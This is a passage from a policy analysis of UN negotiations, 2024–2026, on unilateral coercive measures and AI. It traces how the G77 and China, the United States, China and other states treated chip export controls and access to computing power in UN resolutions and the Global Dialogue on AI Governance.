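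Paragraph 52 does not seem to have been part of that bargain, since its wording did not change after 13 December. Elsewhere, negotiators removed "misinformation and disinformation" from a list of online harms in paragraph 57, which suited the United States. They also replaced a planned separate "segment" for governments at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on Internet policy, with a looser call for a dialogue. The Group regretted both changes. But the adopted text includes a phrase the Group had asked for, "countries and territories under foreign occupation", which was not in the third revision. Israel disassociated itself from that phrase.

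The procedure was widely unpopular, and on 17 December the Group, India, Iran and Israel all complained that it lacked transparency. This lack of transparency makes it difficult to tell who conceded what in exchange for paragraph 52, or whether the Group's negotiators had much chance to defend the earlier wording.

### What governments said at adoption

An automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), records states' explanations of position, in which they say how they read a text or which parts they do not accept. The United States said it had not called a vote but had reservations. Its first concern was international governance of the Internet. It then objected to the AI fellowship as bureaucracy, to references to disinformation and hate speech, and to language on climate change and gender. It addressed unilateral coercive measures only after these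 objections, defending economic sanctions as "lawful, legitimate, important, appropriate, and effective tools" against malign activity and threats to peace.

The American delegate disassociated the United States from "any language" contrary to its stated positions, without mentioning export controls or paragraph 52. Whether the disclaimer covers paragraph 52 depends on how one reads it. If the paragraph concerns only unlawful measures, as Washington holds, it does not contradict the American position that US sanctions are lawful, and the disclaimer does not apply. The disclaimer is useful to the United States mainly if somebody later cites the paragraph as a condemnation of all unilateral measures.

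Ukraine was more direct and recorded a reservation specifically to paragraph 52. It called restrictive measures "a legitimate foreign policy tool when adopted in accordance with international law". Read literally, the paragraph is compatible with this view. But Ukraine depends on other countries' sanctions and export controls to keep money and electronics from Russia's arms industry, so it had an obvious reason not to leave the paragraph's interpretation to Russia.

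Russia welcomed the document for reflecting, in the interpreter's words, the "inacceptability of illegitimate unilateral measures" that circumvent international law. This treats the qualifier as a description of unilateral measures in general, much as China's ambassador had done in his speech that October. Russia and Ukraine read the same sentence in opposite ways within minutes of its adoption.

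Iraq, speaking for the Group, said that references to coercive measures "were diluted" and did not reflect their effects on access to technology, knowledge transfer and digital capacity-building in developing countries. It objected to "reliance on general formulation". This accurately describes the change of 13 December, but the earlier wording was also general, as was its source, the Group's own paragraph 59bis. The specific passages, on platforms and on equipment, were already gone by the first revision. The Group's complaint did not name export controls, chips or AI. It listed coercive measures third among its regrets, after the omission of "common but differentiated responsibilities" (the principle that richer states should carry more of the burden) and the weak language on finance.

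Iran called the language "substantially inadequate and non-operationalized" and regretted the lack of a mechanism to deal with such measures, including their extraterritorial effects. It also spoke of "technological denial", the closest anyone at the meeting came to describing the chip controls.

No other member of the Group raised the subject on its own behalf. Nigeria endorsed Iraq's statement and added a reservation about gender-related terms. India spoke at length about finance, technology transfer and AI training, and Saudi Arabia about national sovereignty and several social issues, but neither mentioned sanctions or export controls. Bangladesh talked about the pace of AI. Argentina distanced itself from the entire 2030 Agenda, including the document that supplied most of paragraph 52. The Group's joint statement is therefore a misleading guide to how much its members cared about this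 paragraph compared with the rest of the text.

The EU, Britain and Japan did not speak at the adoption meeting, but this does not show that they had changed position. Britain had told the Assembly the year before that its sanctions comply with international law, and on that view it could accept paragraph 52 without comment.

### What the sentence is worth

The resolution does not bind states. The United States said that it does not create or change any rights or obligations. Iran called it "non-legally binding and voluntary" and said it was not committed to any part that contradicts its national laws and policies, including the paragraph against Internet shutdowns. That position makes it difficult for Iran to expect the United States to treat paragraph 52 as a duty.

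The sentence has some value for the Group as agreed language. The Group's negotiators can now cite a 2025 digital text containing a call against unilateral measures, which they could not do with the Compact. But when they next ask for "any unilateral measure", or for the words "financial or trade", other delegations can offer the shorter version as the latest one that everybody accepted. In paragraph 2 of the resolution, governments also reaffirm the 2003 declaration in which the broader wording first appeared, so a Cuban or Chinese delegate can reasonably argue that paragraph 52 adds to the old commitment and does not replace it. However, that argument needs explaining, and the newer sentence is easier to copy.

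The paragraph does almost nothing to constrain chip exports, because it depends on a finding of unlawfulness that no tribunal has made. Even if every state had accepted it without reservation, the US Commerce Department could have kept deciding licences as before.

It may be more useful in the follow-up. Governments agreed to review progress on the resolution's outcomes every two years, and UN agencies are to report in 2027 on how they will carry them out. No agency is specifically assigned to record how unilateral measures affect access to technology, so the Group would have to bring its own evidence. The most persuasive evidence would be cases in which a named measure kept a particular technology from a hospital, university or company, but the Group offered no such cases when the Assembly adopted the text.

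## UN texts and talks on AI, 2024–2026: access without the word "coercive"

While governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Group's statements in these talks focused mostly on money, skills and computing capacity. In May 2026 the Group also objected to measures that restrict the flow of technology, but did not call them coercive.

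### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States introduced resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among the co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The American delegate said that her country had engaged with more than 120 others on the text, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China's resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, passed by consensus on 1 July with American support. The table compares both with resolution 79/325, which set up the panel and the Dialogue.

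| Subject | 78/265 (US-led, March 2024) | 78/311 (China-led, July 2024) | 79/325 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Help developing countries to "harness data and compute resources" | "Lift obstacles", including by expanding access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills | Discuss access to AI applications and capacity in high-performance computing |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms | No mention |
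| Non-discriminatory business environment | States recognise a need for collaboration to promote one | States call on the international community to provide and promote one | No mention |
| Other states' restrictions | No mention | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" | No mention |

The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), mentions compute by name, while the Chinese text, the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), does not. An export licence could count as one of the "obstacles" in the Chinese text, but the remedies listed there are better suited to a lack of money or training.

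Both texts call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems, and both define that life cycle to include "sale" and "procurement". A Chinese lawyer could therefore argue that refusing to sell to certain countries is discriminatory. But both texts refer to the life cycle of non-military AI systems, and neither mentions chips, which weakens the argument.

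Fu Cong, China's ambassador, used the phrase to criticise the United States on the day the Assembly adopted China's resolution. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that he criticised a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He called the restrictions "sanctions" and said US actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had accepted the same wording in its own resolution three months earlier.

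In the preamble to the Chinese text, states note with concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter "could hinder" the development of AI. This is as close as either resolution comes to the Group's complaint, but "actions" might also mean cyberattacks or the theft of trade secrets as well as sanctions, and states do not promise to refrain from anything. China had been much more direct in October 2023, when it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures".

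Member states held four rounds of consultations on the Chinese draft, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). China may have begun with wording closer to its own initiative and given it up for American support, but this is an inference from comparing the two texts. The outcome suited both governments. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said the resolution "was negotiated so it would further the vision and approach" Washington had set out in March. China got a phrase it could quote against American restrictions and more than 140 sponsors for a text on the needs of developing countries.

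### The panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI and a Dialogue that meets for up to two days a year. One of the Dialogue's subjects is access to AI applications. This is a modest aim, because people in a country can use a chatbot over the Internet even if the country has no advanced chips.

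Negotiators also tightened the exclusion of military matters. In a June 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), they only recalled that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. The adopted text limits the panel and the Dialogue themselves to that domain. The United States defends its chip controls on military grounds, so it can say that any complaint about them falls outside the Dialogue's mandate.

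The talks lasted eight months, with Kenya negotiating for the Group. The G77 and China statement at their opening, on 17 January 2025, was about the digital divide, infrastructure and skills. Its one link to unilateral measures was indirect. The Group asked that the use of AI take account, "as appropriate", of the 2003 information-society declaration, in which governments urged each other to refrain from unilateral measures that break international law.

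When the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August, Iraq said that the Group would not compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. The G77 and China statement also lists participation in nominations to the panel, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity for both bodies. It does not mention a failed demand for wording on unilateral measures. Iraq complained openly in December about diluted wording on that subject, so it would probably have complained in August too if the Group had pressed for such wording and failed. A member could still have raised the subject in a closed session.

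### One sentence in May

At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Iraq asked for technology transfer and affordable finance, and said that scientific advice should help developing countries foster "technological autonomy". The G77 and China statement at the launch does not mention coercive measures, although the Group's ministers condemned them at length that same month. The G77 and China statement of 13 January 2026 does not mention them either. In it, the Group asked for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries" and for help for developing countries in building their own AI capabilities.

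On 8 May 2026, Uruguay delivered the G77 and China statement at a preparatory session in New York. In one sentence, it warned that measures that "restrict technology flows" could widen the AI divide and "must be carefully examined", along with undue limits on access to finance, training and know-how. It said the Group was reiterating this point, although none of the four earlier statements had included it.

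The sentence covers export controls more clearly than paragraph 52 of the information-society review. A licence requirement for AI chips restricts the flow of technology whatever its motive, and the Group did not limit its objection to measures that break international law. But the Group's request was mild. It named no country or product and did not say who should examine the measures, so a government could reply that it examines its own controls whenever it revises them.

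The Group dropped even this in July, when Gabriela González of Uruguay told the Dialogue in Geneva that AI was "first and foremost" a development issue. She set out four priorities: capacity-building, voluntary finance, a Dialogue that leads to practical cooperation, and better coordination among UN bodies. Neither her speech nor the longer written G77 and China statement mentions coercive measures, export controls or restrictions on technology flows.

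### Who raised the subject in Geneva

The next speaker, Zambia's ambassador Eunice Luambia, did raise unilateral measures. She spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, which is separate from the G77. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) shows that China and Zambia had jointly chaired the group's meeting in New York that May. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Setting the Scene*, Luambia said the Friends reiterated that states were "strongly urged" to refrain from "unilateral economic measures not in accordance with international law and the UN Charter".

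This repeats paragraph 52 almost word for word but omits its clause on harm to development. Within seven months of the paragraph's adoption, diplomats were reusing the sentence in a meeting on AI, which it does not mention. They used the new, shorter wording rather than the 2030 Agenda's. Luambia also called for safeguarding supply chain stability but, like the Group, did not use the word "coercive".

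China's own speech did refer to coercion. Jia Guide, its ambassador in Geneva, said that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This concerns pressure on buyers, whereas the chip controls mainly restrict sellers, but the two can overlap. In May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the Biden administration's chip quotas, the US Commerce Department also warned companies that using Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei could breach US export controls.

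Among other members, Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries held 90 per cent of the world's compute, a criticism that applies to China as well as the United States. Mohamed Menfi, who heads Libya's Presidential Council, blamed "bad will" in the sharing of resources and technology, but also a shortage of finance and researchers.

Cuba has been more specific on other occasions. At an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, its communications minister, Mayra Arevich, called the US embargo the main obstacle to the country's digital development. Radio Grito de Baire's *US Blockade Limits Cuba’s Digital Development, Officials in India Report* quotes her as saying that the embargo limits access to technologies and platforms essential for AI. In a speech published by the Cuban Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Cuba's ambassador to the UN, Ernesto Soberón Guzmán, argued more generally that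 the unequal benefits of new technologies are partly due to unilateral coercive measures. Iran spoke of "technological denial" at the information-society review in December 2025.

### Why the Group said so little

The best-supported explanation is that members want different things from Washington and Beijing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that ten new partners joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, at or after its June summit. Five of them belong to the Group: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. El Salvador also co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, where its vice-president told the meeting about joining Pax Silica. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

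A statement on behalf of all 134 G77 members has to be acceptable to governments on both sides of this competition. The Group of Friends is voluntary, so a country that dislikes its wording can stay out. This difference may explain the G77's restraint, though no official has publicly said so. It is consistent with the "peaceful uses" votes, in which many members declined to support China's texts on export restrictions.

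The Group may also have wanted to avoid a dispute with potential donors. Its main requests, for finance and capacity-building, depend on voluntary contributions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced in Geneva that he would soon present plans for a Global Fund for AI. This too is inference, and it does not explain why the Group raised the matter in May, when it wanted the same funding.

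Some members may have thought that the complaint belonged elsewhere. On 7 July, the Dialogue's second day, the General Assembly debated the Cuban embargo. According to a UN transcript, Namibia said that unilateral coercive measures should not be used to undermine sovereign states. Members had clearly not given up their general opposition to such measures. The Dialogue's co-chairs also wrote its summary themselves, so there was no negotiated outcome in which to place agreed language. But this also meant that a complaint could not have delayed a text, so members risked little by making one. The choice of forum therefore explains the absence of the complaint less than the members' differing interests do.

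### The American and European replies

The United States objected to the UN's role in AI more than to anything the Group said about technology restrictions. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that it voiced this opposition at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay, a member of the Group, voted against, while the United States' European allies voted in favour.

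Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he warned against bureaucracy and centralised control. He also urged developing countries to build national AI systems on American technology, which Washington presents as "real AI sovereignty", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. The Group and China also use the word "sovereignty", but China uses it to mean freedom to choose a supplier, while Kratsios was promoting American technology.

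The United States still took part in Geneva at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, stressed adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, emphasised the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The Group had not challenged export controls, so neither official had to respond on that issue.

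Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs recorded calls in their summary for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. They listed "persistent divides" in these areas among four areas of emerging convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This is close to what the Group asked for in July. A stronger text may be possible in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York, are to hold intergovernmental negotiations on "common understandings" about AI governance priorities.

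### What keeps developing countries short of compute

In May, the Group claimed that restrictions on technology widen the AI divide. The UN panel's first report provides a rough way to test this claim. Tanner and colleagues cite its estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries, including those in Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

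China, the main target of the chip controls, therefore has more of this capacity than all other countries combined, excluding the United States. Its size and wealth account for much of that, and it would probably have more without the controls. But since May 2025 the United States has had no general licence requirement for exporting these chips to most of Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. Those countries still have very little compute, so US export controls cannot be the main cause of their shortage.

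Even the quotas of January 2025 would have been too high to affect most members. Filling the default ceiling of about 50,000 H100 chips would have cost about $1.5 billion, and the chips alone would draw about 35 megawatts at full load. A higher ceiling doesn't help a government that can't afford or power a tenth of that number.

Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. Two weeks later, in Shanghai, he said that many of these countries received "just a trickle" of private investment and that a third of humanity was still offline, as Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports.

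More chips would not provide basic internet connections. El Salvador distributed more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets to schools, but its vice-president said some pupils in mountainous areas played solitaire on theirs because they could not get online. He was speaking at a session transcribed as the UN's *Bridging AI divides*. At the same session, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme listed gaps in affordable compute, skills and institutions' ability to keep pace with the AI already entering their countries. The Group's statement in May gives far more space to cost, energy, data, skills and finance than to restrictions.

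In countries under heavy sanctions, however, these causes are hard to separate. In Delhi, Arevich said that the embargo also threatened the energy supply of Cuba's digital infrastructure, and referred to new US tariffs on countries that supply the island with oil. If she is right, a power cut in a Cuban data centre is partly an effect of sanctions, although a survey of infrastructure would record it as a shortage of electricity. Sanctions can also cause a shortage of finance when banks refuse lawful payments. This supports the Group's claim for Cuba, and probably for Iran, but those two countries have only about 100 million of the several billion people in the Group's member states.

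For the rest, the stronger argument is that US controls may leave developing countries with fewer future alternatives to Nvidia and higher prices, because the controls limit Chinese companies' access to the factories and equipment they need to make advanced chips. In the short run, the controls may have the opposite effect, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China are available to other buyers. None of the Group's AI statements contains evidence on prices or lost orders that would show which effect is larger.
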